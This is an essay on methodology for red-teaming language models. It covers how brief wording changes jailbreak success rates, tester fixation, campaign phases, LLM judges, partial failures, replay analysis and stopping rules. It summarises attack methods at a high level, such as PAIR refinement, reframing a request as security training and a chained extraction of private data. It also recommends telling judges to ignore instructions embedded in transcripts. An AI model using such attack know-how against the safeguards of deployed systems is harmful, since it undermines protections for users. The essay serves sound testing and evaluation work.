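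*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found these rules in a review of 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones. It lists 13 ways in which instructions differ. Some concern the text, such as its length and whether it names a particular harm, defines it or gives examples. Others concern the conditions, such as pay, expertise and time, which ranged from half an hour to two weeks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) had already surveyed the field and listed questions for organisers to settle before an exercise.

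### How the instructions changed the success rate

Feffer and colleagues then tested some of these differences on an automated attacker. They took instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific added a request about making a particular poison.

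The attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them with PAIR, which revises a message over several attempts. With five open models as targets, this came to 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Success rate by description of the risk | Broad | Middle | Specific |
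|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, the broadest and the most specific descriptions both produced higher success rates than the middle level. But the most specific description beat the middle one only for psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, each added level of detail lowered the success rate. The largest target, GLM-5.2, complied with 13.9% of attacks under the broad description of physical harm and about 5% under either of the narrower ones. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggered its refusals.

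The levels also differed in subject. For loss of autonomy, the middle level was copyright infringement, and the most specific was a request for a long passage from one novel. Each kind of harm had only one such sequence, so a different middle level might have produced a different pattern.

The result is less certain than the large number of attacks suggests, because each level of detail had only 15 sets of instructions. The statistical model accounts for differences between source texts, kinds of harm and targets, but not between individual sets. If attacks from the same set had a remaining correlation of just 0.01, the 2.2-point gap between the broad and middle levels would have a margin of error of about 3 points. However, Feffer and colleagues found the same pattern when a frontier model rewrote the instructions and wrote a new set of attacks, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

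Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions explicitly defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). These comparisons are weaker evidence, because only two of the five source texts had examples and only two had definitions. Meta's text, one of the two with definitions, also limited messages to 30 words, which may have reduced the success rate more than the definitions did. I would not remove definitions from a brief on this evidence, since testers and judges need to agree on what counts as a failure.

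The instructions mattered nearly as much as the target. After allowing for the other factors, a typical change in the kind of harm assigned multiplied or divided the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target by about 1.31. Few reported failures in an area may therefore reflect the instructions as well as the model. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them if the full text would help attackers.

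Feffer and colleagues measured success rates here, not how many different weaknesses each set of instructions uncovered. Examples could raise the success rate while leading every attack to the same weakness. No people took part in the tests. A model followed instructions written for humans, so any effect on human testers is an inference.

### Fixation in human testers

A method that has worked before can stop people from seeing a better one. In 1942, Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water with three jars. In one puzzle, they had to measure 100 units using jars that held 21, 127 and 3. They could do this by filling the largest jar, pouring off 21, and then pouring off 3 twice. After several puzzles with the same solution, people kept using it when a simpler one was available. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a goal of 20 units, the long method still works, but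 so does filling the first jar and pouring off 3. A tester who has succeeded five times with role play might likewise keep using it on a model that would answer a plain question.

Other people's solutions can have a similar effect. Jansson and Smith (1991) asked student designers for ideas for products such as a bicycle rack for a car and a spill-proof coffee cup. Some also saw a picture of an existing design with deliberate faults, and they tended to repeat its features even when told to avoid them. Telling testers not to copy the examples in a brief may therefore achieve little.

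Later attempts to reproduce the result mostly failed. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, Purcell and colleagues saw fixation only when the example used principles from the designer's own field. If red-teaming works the same way, an example of a software exploit would narrow a security engineer's search more than a nurse's. But unlike most designers, red-teamers learn within seconds whether an attack worked. That could help them abandon a bad idea, or it could make them more likely to stick with a good one, as in the water-jar puzzles.

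There is little direct evidence from red-teaming. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 people worked with tools that rewrote their attack prompts, for example in the voice of an invented character. All 11 built further attacks from the rewritten prompts, and some of these attacks succeeded. One participant said that seeing a rewritten prompt made it clearer how to vary the next one. The rewritten prompts evidently helped, but they may also have kept people from trying unrelated attacks, which the study could not show without a comparison group.

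*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) recruited students and graduates affected by a South Korean prejudice against universities outside Seoul. The instructions referred testers who got stuck to a card of strategy hints, so this group also had access to other people's ideas. No published study seems to have compared testers who saw earlier findings with testers who did not. A large campaign could make this comparison with little extra work by showing a few findings to a random half of its testers and counting the distinct failures each half finds.

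### Assigning areas to testers

Organisers can assign subjects to keep testers from crowding into familiar ones. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave 225 testers randomly generated tasks. Each task named a rule for the model to break, a use such as searching for information, and how aggressively to attack. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a demographic group. Testers chose their own topic but had to commit to it before the conversation began. They produced 8,360 dialogues with an average of 16.4 turns.

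Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples of dialogues into 20 groups by subject. The samples came from STAR, from Anthropic's 2022 project, from a public exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference, and from real users who had flagged a model's behaviour. The three largest groups held 56% of the STAR dialogues, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. By this measure, STAR's assigned tasks did not spread the testers more evenly, but they did focus them on the subjects the organisers wanted, mainly gender, race and medicine. The more open instructions also led to clusters, but on subjects the organisers had not singled out, such as malicious requests and private data.

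All three projects largely missed the subjects that real users flagged most. Advice and recommendations accounted for 30% of the flagged conversations but only 1.3% of STAR's and even less of the other two projects'. Another 13% of the flagged conversations concerned software and images. STAR had none of these, partly because its testers couldn't upload files. Not all the flagged conversations were dangerous, and they came from different interactions with different aims. Still, an organiser who chooses every test area from a safety policy could miss much of what goes wrong in ordinary use.

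Random assignment also makes areas easier to compare, because testers can't all choose the ones they expect to be easy. In STAR, neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference, but the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. STAR's comparison with other projects is less reliable, because Weidinger and colleagues used existing datasets with different testers and models. They warn that a tester can keep only so many requirements in mind (they used at most five) and that experts may do worse when the task is rigid. An expert could treat the assignment as a starting point.

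A team can decide which areas to assign by starting with the harm a product might do. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend starting there in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws on more than 80 operations at Microsoft. The same model poses different risks as a writing assistant than as a tool for summarising patients' records. The model's abilities also matter, since a small model that can't read encoded text doesn't need a phase of encoded attacks.

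Bullwinkel and colleagues use automation to test more widely and to repeat tests, and rely on people to set priorities and judge specialised or emotional material. They also test by acting as ordinary users who mean no harm. In one operation, they held many conversations as people in distress, including someone who had lost a relative. These lessons come from long experience, but the team did not run the same campaign under two plans to see which found more problems.

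### When to share findings

Sharing a finding lets other testers build on it. In one Microsoft operation, testers discovered the names of a system's internal functions, used them to get the system to write a script, and then ran the script to extract private data. If three testers had each known only one step and never talked to each other, they might have reported three minor oddities.

Sharing successes also draws testers away from looking for other weaknesses. Suppose a tester working alone has a 10% chance of finding a certain weakness in a day. With ten independent testers, the chance that at least one finds it is 65%. If news of another success draws eight of them away, the chance falls to 19%. This loss is easy to overlook because the eight may learn a great deal about the known weakness. Automated attackers narrow in much the same way, and Tava suggests tracking how varied the attacks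 are alongside their success rate.

Keeping testers independent also has a drawback, because several of them will spend time finding the same obvious fault. The duplicates are somewhat useful because the amount of overlap helps to estimate how many faults remain unfound. *OpenRT* (2026), a toolkit of automated attacks, recommends varied methods for discovery and narrower ones for known weaknesses. For testers, that would mean working separately at first and sharing findings later.

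Organisers can share some information with testers and withhold the rest. All testers can know which tools the product has and what its error messages mean, because this saves time without pointing to a particular attack. A coordinator who writes no probes can read every result and send urgent findings to the developer at once. Bullwinkel and colleagues favour repeated rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can introduce new risks. If the developer repairs a fault during a round, later conversations test a changed system, so it makes sense to save non-urgent repairs for the end of the round.

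### A plan for 1,000 conversations

The following plan keeps testers apart at first, shares findings later, and holds some testers back throughout. The split is an illustration that no study has validated.

| Phase | Conversations | What testers know | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fresh starts across assigned areas | 400 | Their area, but nobody else's findings | Weaknesses that appear early in a new chat |
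| 2. Selected probes after ordinary use or earlier probes | 200 | The exact script | Whether a history exposes or conceals a weakness |
| 3. Long conversations that follow leads | 250 | All findings so far | Weaknesses that need preparation or several steps |
| 4. Fresh starts by uninformed testers | 150 | A broad brief and no findings | Weaknesses that the other phases overlooked |

In phase 1, 20 testers could each hold one conversation in each of 20 areas, with each tester taking the areas in a different order, so that no area's results depend on one person's habits. The brief should leave out worked examples of attacks. A random half of the testers could receive a broad description of each area, and the rest a specific one. A poor choice of wording would then affect only half the testers, and comparing the two groups would provide some of the missing evidence about how wording affects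 human testers.

Twenty conversations are enough to notice large problems but may miss rare ones. A weakness that appears in 5% of conversations has only a 64% chance of turning up at least once in twenty. If the same trick keeps appearing in different areas, the assignments have varied the subject but not the attack. If no attack succeeds, the organiser should ask the testers to attack a deliberately weakened model to check that they can find faults.

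If one area has produced most of the successes halfway through, the organiser should record it as a lead for phase 3 and still give the other areas their full 20 conversations. The organiser can move an area's remaining conversations to a new area only if the original one turns out not to apply, as with image attacks on a product that accepts only text.

Phase 2 could take ten probes and send each one ten times after ordinary tasks and ten times after earlier probes. Some of the probes should be ones that failed in phase 1, so that testers can see whether earlier turns make them succeed. Each probe also needs about ten new attempts in a fresh context for comparison. The phase 1 results can't serve this purpose, since a probe chosen for its success may have succeeded by chance. These extra attempts are short, so the plan doesn't count them among the 1,000.

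With 100 attempts per condition, an observed fall from 40% to 25% means the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. The phase can therefore detect a large average effect, but not a small one or an effect on a single probe. If the earlier successes don't recur even in fresh contexts, they were probably due to chance or a lenient judge, and the team should find out which before following them up. Phase 3 should include fewer long conversations and more fresh starts if histories mostly conceal weaknesses, and more long conversations if histories mostly expose them.

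Examples and shared notes belong in phase 3. A limit of 25 conversations per lead would leave room for at least ten leads. The phase is failing if the conversations look different but keep reaching the same failure, so the coordinator should count new distinct failures after every 50 conversations. If a block of 50 adds none, the rest of the budget can go back to fresh starts, preferably in areas that phase 1 barely covered. When a long conversation succeeds, repeating its last message in fresh contexts shows whether the weakness depended on the earlier turns.

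Phase 3's 250 conversations are a quarter of the total, but they account for 47% of the turns if the fresh starts average 4 turns, the repeats 10 and the long conversations 15. A team that pays by the turn may want to make this phase smaller.

Phase 4 can run at the same time as phase 3, while there is still money to investigate any new faults. Ten new testers might hold 15 conversations each, with no assigned areas. If they mostly rediscover known faults, the earlier phases probably covered what testers like these would find. If they find several new ones, the list of areas was too narrow, and the organiser should add areas and reassign phase 3 conversations to them.

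The new testers should differ from the first group in background, or they may miss the same problems. Unusual phrases from the shared notes in their prompts would suggest that somebody has passed the findings on. The organiser should avoid using these 150 conversations to pursue a promising lead from phase 3, because once testers have seen the findings, they can't go back to working without them.

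## Scoring, reproducing findings and deciding when to stop

Earlier results can influence judges as well as testers. If a model scores many replies in one long conversation, each verdict becomes part of the history for the next. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts change later ones. Twelve models from five providers answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items, for example whether a piece of code was ready for use or whether a forum comment was appropriate. Each item came either at the start of a new conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit collected each verdict ten times, which took 84,088 calls.

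The history changed a judge's most common answer in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The share was 29% for code, 11% for forum comments and 6% for judgments of whether meals were healthy.

Temkit gives the average shift as about five percentage points, but this figure combines changes in "no" answers with changes in "yes" answers. The rate of "no" answers fell by 11 points after the mostly-"no" histories and by 10 after the balanced ones, while the rate of "yes" answers rose by 5 after the mostly-"yes" histories. All three changes are towards "yes", and they average about 9 points. Temkit's summary, however, says that histories pushed the judges towards "no". A separate measurement of two models' probabilities supports the figures rather than the summary. The study is therefore better evidence that a history changes verdicts than it is of the direction of the change.

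The conversation history shifted judges' verdicts most on items where the judges were uncertain. On Temkit's measure, the shift was 13.5 points where a judge's verdicts in fresh contexts varied most and 4.1 points where they never varied. The average shift was as large after 5 turns as after 50, though it kept growing in a follow-up on Llama 3.2 3B. The shift also depended on what the history contained. In a follow-up on code review, 50 balanced verdicts moved GPT-4.1 Nano by 30 points, while 50 factual questions, such as the capital of France, moved it by 5.

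The size of the average effect is uncertain because Temkit's software could not read a "yes" or "no" in 7% of the replies. Leaving those replies out gives an average shift of 0.17 standard deviations. The lower bound is 0.025, which assumes that every unreadable reply went against the effect, though this is unlikely. None of the tasks involved judging whether an attack on a target had succeeded, so the error rate for red-teaming could also be quite different.

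Temkit also had three models judge 21 items in a row, so that their own earlier verdicts formed the history. In one run, the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, so the share of "no" answers should have risen even if the history had no effect. It rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item, but the average shift from each item's verdict in a fresh context was only 1.5 points. When Temkit alternated good and bad items, the steady rise disappeared, but the average shift was 12 points. Mixing the items is Temkit's second choice for teams that can't avoid long judging sessions, and these results give little assurance that it works.

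Temkit's first choice is judging each item in a fresh context, which removes the earlier verdicts. Temkit warns that this costs more because it loses the discount for repeated text. But a long judging session resends all the earlier text with each new item, so it isn't always cheaper.

### What the judge should see

A judge with a fresh context can still be given the target's whole conversation. It can receive a single message that contains the scoring instructions and the full transcript, marked as material to assess. The next transcript goes to a new conversation with the same instructions, so the judge has no history from earlier scoring.

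The message to the judge should leave out earlier scores, other judges' opinions and the tester's view of whether the attack worked. It should also tell the judge to ignore any instructions in the transcript, since an attack written for the target may also affect the judge.

If a judge reads the conversation history and scores long conversations more strictly, the results could show a context effect that the target doesn't have. When a probe makes sense on its own, the tester can avoid this by showing the judge only the probe and the reply. When a question is harmful only because of something the user said earlier, the judge needs the transcript, so a person should check a sample of the scores from each condition.

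### Agreement between judges

Using several judges shows how much a result depends on the choice of judge. In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each scored every reply in 15 attack conversations of up to ten turns. The same three models were also the targets. Each judge received the attack's goal, the scoring scale and the current reply, but not the earlier turns or the other judges' scores. The scale ran from 1, a plain refusal, to 5, a complete and usable answer. An attack succeeded if at least two judges gave a reply 4 or more.

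Four of the 15 attacks succeeded, three of them on the first turn. All the judges agreed on those four. Most disagreements were between scores of 1 and 2. For example, two judges gave one of GPT-5.2's refusals a 1, while Gemini gave it a 2 because the reply had acknowledged the subject. Such disagreements don't change the success rate, but they would matter to someone tracking how firmly a model refuses.

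Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the panel prevented errors a single judge would have made, but the study had no human labels to show whether the outvoted judge was wrong. Three models may also make the same mistake, and their agreement would then make a wrong verdict look reliable.

Simple agreement rates can also look better than they are when most attacks fail. Suppose two judges each mark 5% of replies as successes completely at random. They will still agree on 90.5% of replies, mostly because both call them failures. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

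$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa, a measure of agreement between judges, is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Two judges who each mark 5% of replies as successes and agree on 95% of replies have a kappa of only 0.47. A simple alternative is to report how many of the replies marked as successes by one judge were also marked as successes by the other.

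People disagree as well. When five people sorted Temkit's items into clearly good, clearly bad and ambiguous, all five agreed on only 41% of them. At least two people should therefore label any sample used to check a model judge, and settle their differences before comparing their labels with the model's.

### Partial and complete failures

A reply can break the rules without being much use to an attacker. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AMT-X*, measured how much this affects the success rate. They attacked six models with seven harmful goals each and repeated the full set of 42 attacks three times. A panel of three models checked whether each reply was complete, whether it contained real values rather than placeholders, and whether it gave specific steps a person could follow. A reply had to pass at least one of these checks to meet the lenient standard and all three to meet the strict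 one.

| Run | Lenient standard | Strict standard | Partial successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| B | 97.6% | 69.0% | 28.6% |
| C | 97.6% | 78.6% | 19.0% |

The lenient rate barely changed between runs, while the strict rate varied by 12 percentage points. With only 42 attacks per run, that is the difference between 28 and 33 successes, which could easily be due to chance. The two rates differed by at least 19 points in every run.

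The two studies define "partial" differently. Owiredu-Ashley gives the middle score to general information that nobody could act on, and counts it as a failed attack. Shen and colleagues' partial successes passed at least one of the three checks, and they count as successes under the lenient standard. A reader who compared the two studies' headline rates would mistake this difference in standards for a difference between the targets.

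The panel also made many errors. Shen and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 34 examples, 20 harmful and 14 not. The panel missed one harmful example and wrongly flagged 5 of the 14 others (36%). With so few examples, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 61%. Shen and colleagues treat the comparison as a rough check, not proof that the panel is accurate.

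False alarms can produce most of a reported success rate. If a judge catches a share $s$ of real successes and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of failed attacks, and the true success rate is $\pi$, the judge will report

$$r = s\pi + f(1 - \pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

If $s$ is 95% and $f$ is 36%, a reported rate of 40% would mean a true rate of about 7%. A tester should use this correction only if the human-labelled sample came from the same campaign and is large enough to estimate $s$ and $f$ well.

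The problem is worse when the judge's scores also guide the attack. In *AMT-X*, the attacker used the panel's scores to decide what to try next and could make up to three attempts at the final stage, each adding another chance of a false alarm. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker may learn to exploit the panel's mistakes. The attacker should therefore never receive scores from the second judge used to confirm its successes.

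### Scoring turns or whole conversations

*ADVERSA* and *AMT-X* both scored individual replies, which shows when an attack succeeded, whereas one score for the whole conversation would hide it. In the one *ADVERSA* success that took more than one turn, the model first refused, and that reply scored 1, 2 and 1. After the attacker presented the request as security training, the next reply scored 4, 5 and 4.

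But replies can also look less serious separately than they are together. If four replies each give a quarter of the instructions for a crime, a judge that sees them separately may call each one partial, even though the user now has all the instructions. A judge that reads the whole transcript can count this as one complete failure, but could also overlook a short harmful passage in a long, otherwise ordinary chat. Neither study scored the same conversations both ways, so they don't show how often the results differ. Scoring every reply, and then the whole transcript once in a separate context, would catch both kinds of failure and measure how often the results differ.

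The judge may also need the user's messages to tell whether the attack was still under way. In early trials, Owiredu-Ashley's attacker model often stopped pursuing its goal after about 15 turns and began thanking the target for its insights. A target would look safe late in such a conversation because the attack had stopped. In the main experiment, the attacker refused to write a message three times, so the target received no attack on those turns. A scoring system should label these cases separately and leave them out of the target's record of refusals.

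### Tracing a finding to its cause

A single successful attack shows that the model can fail, but not how often or why. To find out, the tester can run several versions of the conversation, each many times. This requires a log of everything the target received, including standing instructions and tool results, along with the model version and sampling settings. Owiredu-Ashley's system also logged each judge's score and reasons for every turn, which helps when an apparent success turns out to be a scoring error.

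In an invented example, a hotel assistant should never reveal where a guest is staying. In the eighth turn of a conversation about a group booking, a tester asks which room Priya Nair is in, and the assistant tells them. The tester then runs each of these versions 50 times.

| Version | Successes out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All seven earlier turns as logged, then the final question | 20 |
| The final question alone | 1 |
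| Turn 3 replaced by an unrelated turn | 4 |
| Any other single earlier turn replaced | 17 to 23 |
| The same user messages, with new replies from the assistant | 6 |

The failure is repeatable, since the question succeeds 40% of the time after the logged history. The original success shouldn't count towards this rate, because the tester chose the conversation because it succeeded. The question rarely works alone, so the history matters, and turn 3 seems to matter most. In that turn, the assistant mistakenly called the user "the group organiser". When the assistant generates new replies, it makes this mistake only some of the time, which would explain why the success rate falls to 12%. The tester can check this explanation by deleting those words from the logged reply and rerunning the conversation.

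Somebody who sends the same eight messages will get the room number about 12% of the time, a figure that helps a developer judge how urgent the problem is. Once the assistant has made its mistake, the chance is 40%, which shows the developer where to repair the problem.

Other results would suggest other causes:

- If the full replay almost never succeeds, the original reply may have been a rare draw or a judging error. The developer may also have updated the system, or the original account may have held saved information. A person should reread the reply, and the tester should repeat the replay on the original account and on a clean one.
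- If the final message succeeds just as often alone, the earlier turns didn't help, and the finding is an ordinary weakness in a fresh context. If it succeeds more often alone, the history was concealing part of the weakness.
- If no single turn matters but the full history does, two turns may be doing the same job, so that either is enough. The tester can remove turns in pairs, or keep one turn at a time.
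- If the attack still works after unrelated tasks replace the whole history, the effect probably comes from being late in a conversation and not from anything the user said.
- If new replies work as well as the logged ones, the user's messages are enough, and the failure doesn't depend on an earlier mistake by the target.

Replacing a turn is usually better than deleting it, because deletion also shortens the conversation. Either change can leave a later message referring to something no longer there, such as an earlier suggestion, and the tester then has to remove that reference too.

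Testing seven turns also raises the risk of a false alarm. If none of the turns mattered and each comparison had a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would appear to matter about 30% of the time. The tester should therefore rerun the turn that stands out before drawing a conclusion. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop from 20 successes to 4, even after seven comparisons, but it could plausibly explain a drop from 20 to 13.

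Tracing this one finding takes about 850 calls, because each new set of replies requires eight calls. A team with many findings can first replay each one ten times and trace only those that recur. If only one turn is important, the team can also find it in fewer runs by replacing half the history at a time.

### How likely is the next conversation to find something new?

A team can't prove that it has found every weakness, but it can estimate how often more of the same testing would reveal a new kind of weakness. Software testers have borrowed a method for this from ecology. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a tester looking for faults in a program to a biologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Both find the common kinds early and can use the rare kinds they have found to estimate how much they are still missing.

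The *Good-Turing estimate* uses the kinds that have appeared exactly once. If $f_1$ kinds of failure appeared once in $n$ independent conversations, the chance that the next conversation shows a new kind is about

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose the 400 fresh conversations in the first phase of the earlier plan reveal 31 kinds of failure, 12 of which appear only once. The estimate is 12/400, or 3%.

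To see why this works, set aside one of the 400 conversations and check whether it shows a kind of failure that the other 399 missed. If each conversation shows at most one kind, this is true for exactly 12 of them, or 3%. The next conversation is in nearly the same position, except that it has 400 earlier ones to compare with instead of 399. In symbols, if kind $i$ appears in any conversation with probability $p_i$, then

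$$E\!\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is the chance that a conversation shows a kind that did not appear in $n-1$ earlier conversations. If one conversation can show several kinds, the right-hand side is instead the expected number of new kinds per conversation.

The 3% estimate is uncertain. If another six kinds appeared exactly twice, the plausible range would be roughly 1% to 5%. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the next failure would be, or how often ordinary users would encounter it, since the testers were trying to cause failures.

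The estimate will also be far too high if the team counts every differently worded success as its own kind, because nearly all of them will then appear only once. Judging errors can also raise it, because false successes often have little in common and so each appears only once. The 12 rare kinds are therefore the first ones to replay. If four turn out to be judging errors, the estimate falls to 2%.

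If no kind of failure appeared exactly once in 400 independent conversations, the estimate is zero, but the true chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind could still be well above zero. If the conversations revealed no failures at all, the usual 95% upper limit on the chance that the next one will reveal a failure is about 0.75% (3 divided by 400). *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, shows how to use the Good-Turing estimate when a test has found no vulnerabilities. Software testers can count harmless discoveries instead, such as parts of the program that a test has run for the first time. Red-teamers have no equally clear equivalent, though they could count new kinds of partial compliance.

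### Why adaptive searches mislead the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every conversation is an independent draw from the same process. A search that learns from its results breaks this assumption. Software testers face the same problem with *greybox fuzzing*, in which a tool sends a program huge numbers of generated inputs. The tool keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the program and alters them to make more, so what it finds early affects what it tries later.

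In 2018, Böhme ran such a tool on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and reported that the ecological estimates still worked reasonably well. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimates designed for non-adaptive testing systematically and substantially understate the remaining risk. As the tool learns, its chance of finding a particular error rises, so its past record makes that error look less likely than it now is. They call this *adaptive bias*. An engineer who trusts the ordinary estimates might stop too early, when reaching the intended level of risk would take a campaign orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposes new estimators for greybox fuzzing, but nobody seems to have tested them on red-teaming.

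A red-teaming campaign can go wrong in the same way, since testers who learn how a target works may get better at finding new faults. The estimate can also be too low if testers narrow their search. Suppose they spend another 250 conversations following leads from the first 400. Ten of the 12 rare failures appear again, and one new kind appears once. Three kinds have now appeared exactly once in 650 conversations, so the formula gives less than 0.5%. The estimate has fallen by more than four-fifths, mainly because the testers returned to failures they already knew.

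The team should therefore keep the first 400 conversations separate and calculate the estimate from those alone. These conversations aren't perfectly independent either, because each tester held 20 of them. Counting the kinds that only one tester found gives a rough idea of how much the result depends on individual testers.

The planned 150 conversations by uninformed testers can check the estimate. At 3% per conversation, four or five should show a kind of failure that the first phase missed. If 15 do, the new testers are probably searching in places the first group neglected. This can happen even if the original estimate was correct, because it applies only to the kind of testing that produced it. For example, four hundred English conversations with no uploaded files provide almost no information about failures in Swahili or failures involving images.

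The overlap between the two groups' findings also gives a rough estimate of the total number of kinds of failure. Suppose the new testers find 14 kinds, 10 of which were among the original 31. They found about a third of the known kinds, so they probably found a similar share of all kinds, which suggests a total of about 31 × 14/10, or 43. The two groups have found 35 between them, leaving about eight still to be found. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy failures, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

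### Choosing when to stop

A stopping rule works best if the team sets it before testing and checks it at fixed points. If testers recalculate the estimate after every conversation and stop as soon as it falls below 1%, they will tend to stop when it is low by chance. A reasonable rule might require an estimate below 1% at two consecutive checks, with no unexplained serious failure remaining. The right limit depends on the harm involved, and no published research seems to have established one for red-teaming.

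A simpler rule is to stop when each new discovery takes too much testing. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of ending a test once it reaches fewer than 10 new program branches per 15 minutes. A red team could move on after 50 conversations without a new kind of failure. This is a sensible way to limit testing effort, but an adaptive search can stop finding new failures because it has become repetitive. The team should try new testers, subjects or histories before concluding that the target has few weaknesses left.

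The overall estimate can also hide differences between areas. If four of the 12 rare failures came from the 20 conversations about medical advice, the estimate for that area would be 20%, compared with about 2% for the rest. The 20% estimate is very uncertain, but it is a good reason to run the next conversations on medical advice.

### What the report needs to include

Readers can't interpret a success rate unless they know how the team produced it. A report needs to include at least the following.

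| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Context policy | Which probes had fresh contexts and which came after a history; what the histories contained, and who wrote the replies in them |
| Order | How the team ordered the probes, and the success rate when each probe came first |
| Resets | What the team cleared between tests, how it checked, what it couldn't clear, the model version and the dates |
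| Attempts | The number per probe, including retries, abandoned conversations, errors and attacker refusals; the rule for stopping |
| Instructions | What human testers or the attacker model received, including examples and earlier findings |
| Judge set-up | The judge's version, instructions and threshold; which text it saw, whether it started fresh, and its error rates against human labels |
| Results by condition | Successes and attempts for each probe in each condition, with partial and complete failures separate |

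The counts matter as much as the percentages. Owiredu-Ashley reports success rates of 40% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% against GPT-5.2, but these are two and one successes out of five, so the results differ by a single success. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges this limitation and warns against treating any of the results as a stable property of a model.

Safety concerns can prevent a team from publishing everything. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts and the descriptions of two goals but released the code, scores and judges' reasons. Shen and colleagues also withheld their transcripts. Outsiders can't replay the findings without this material, so the team could have an independent tester with access to the full logs repeat a random sample and publish how many succeeded again.
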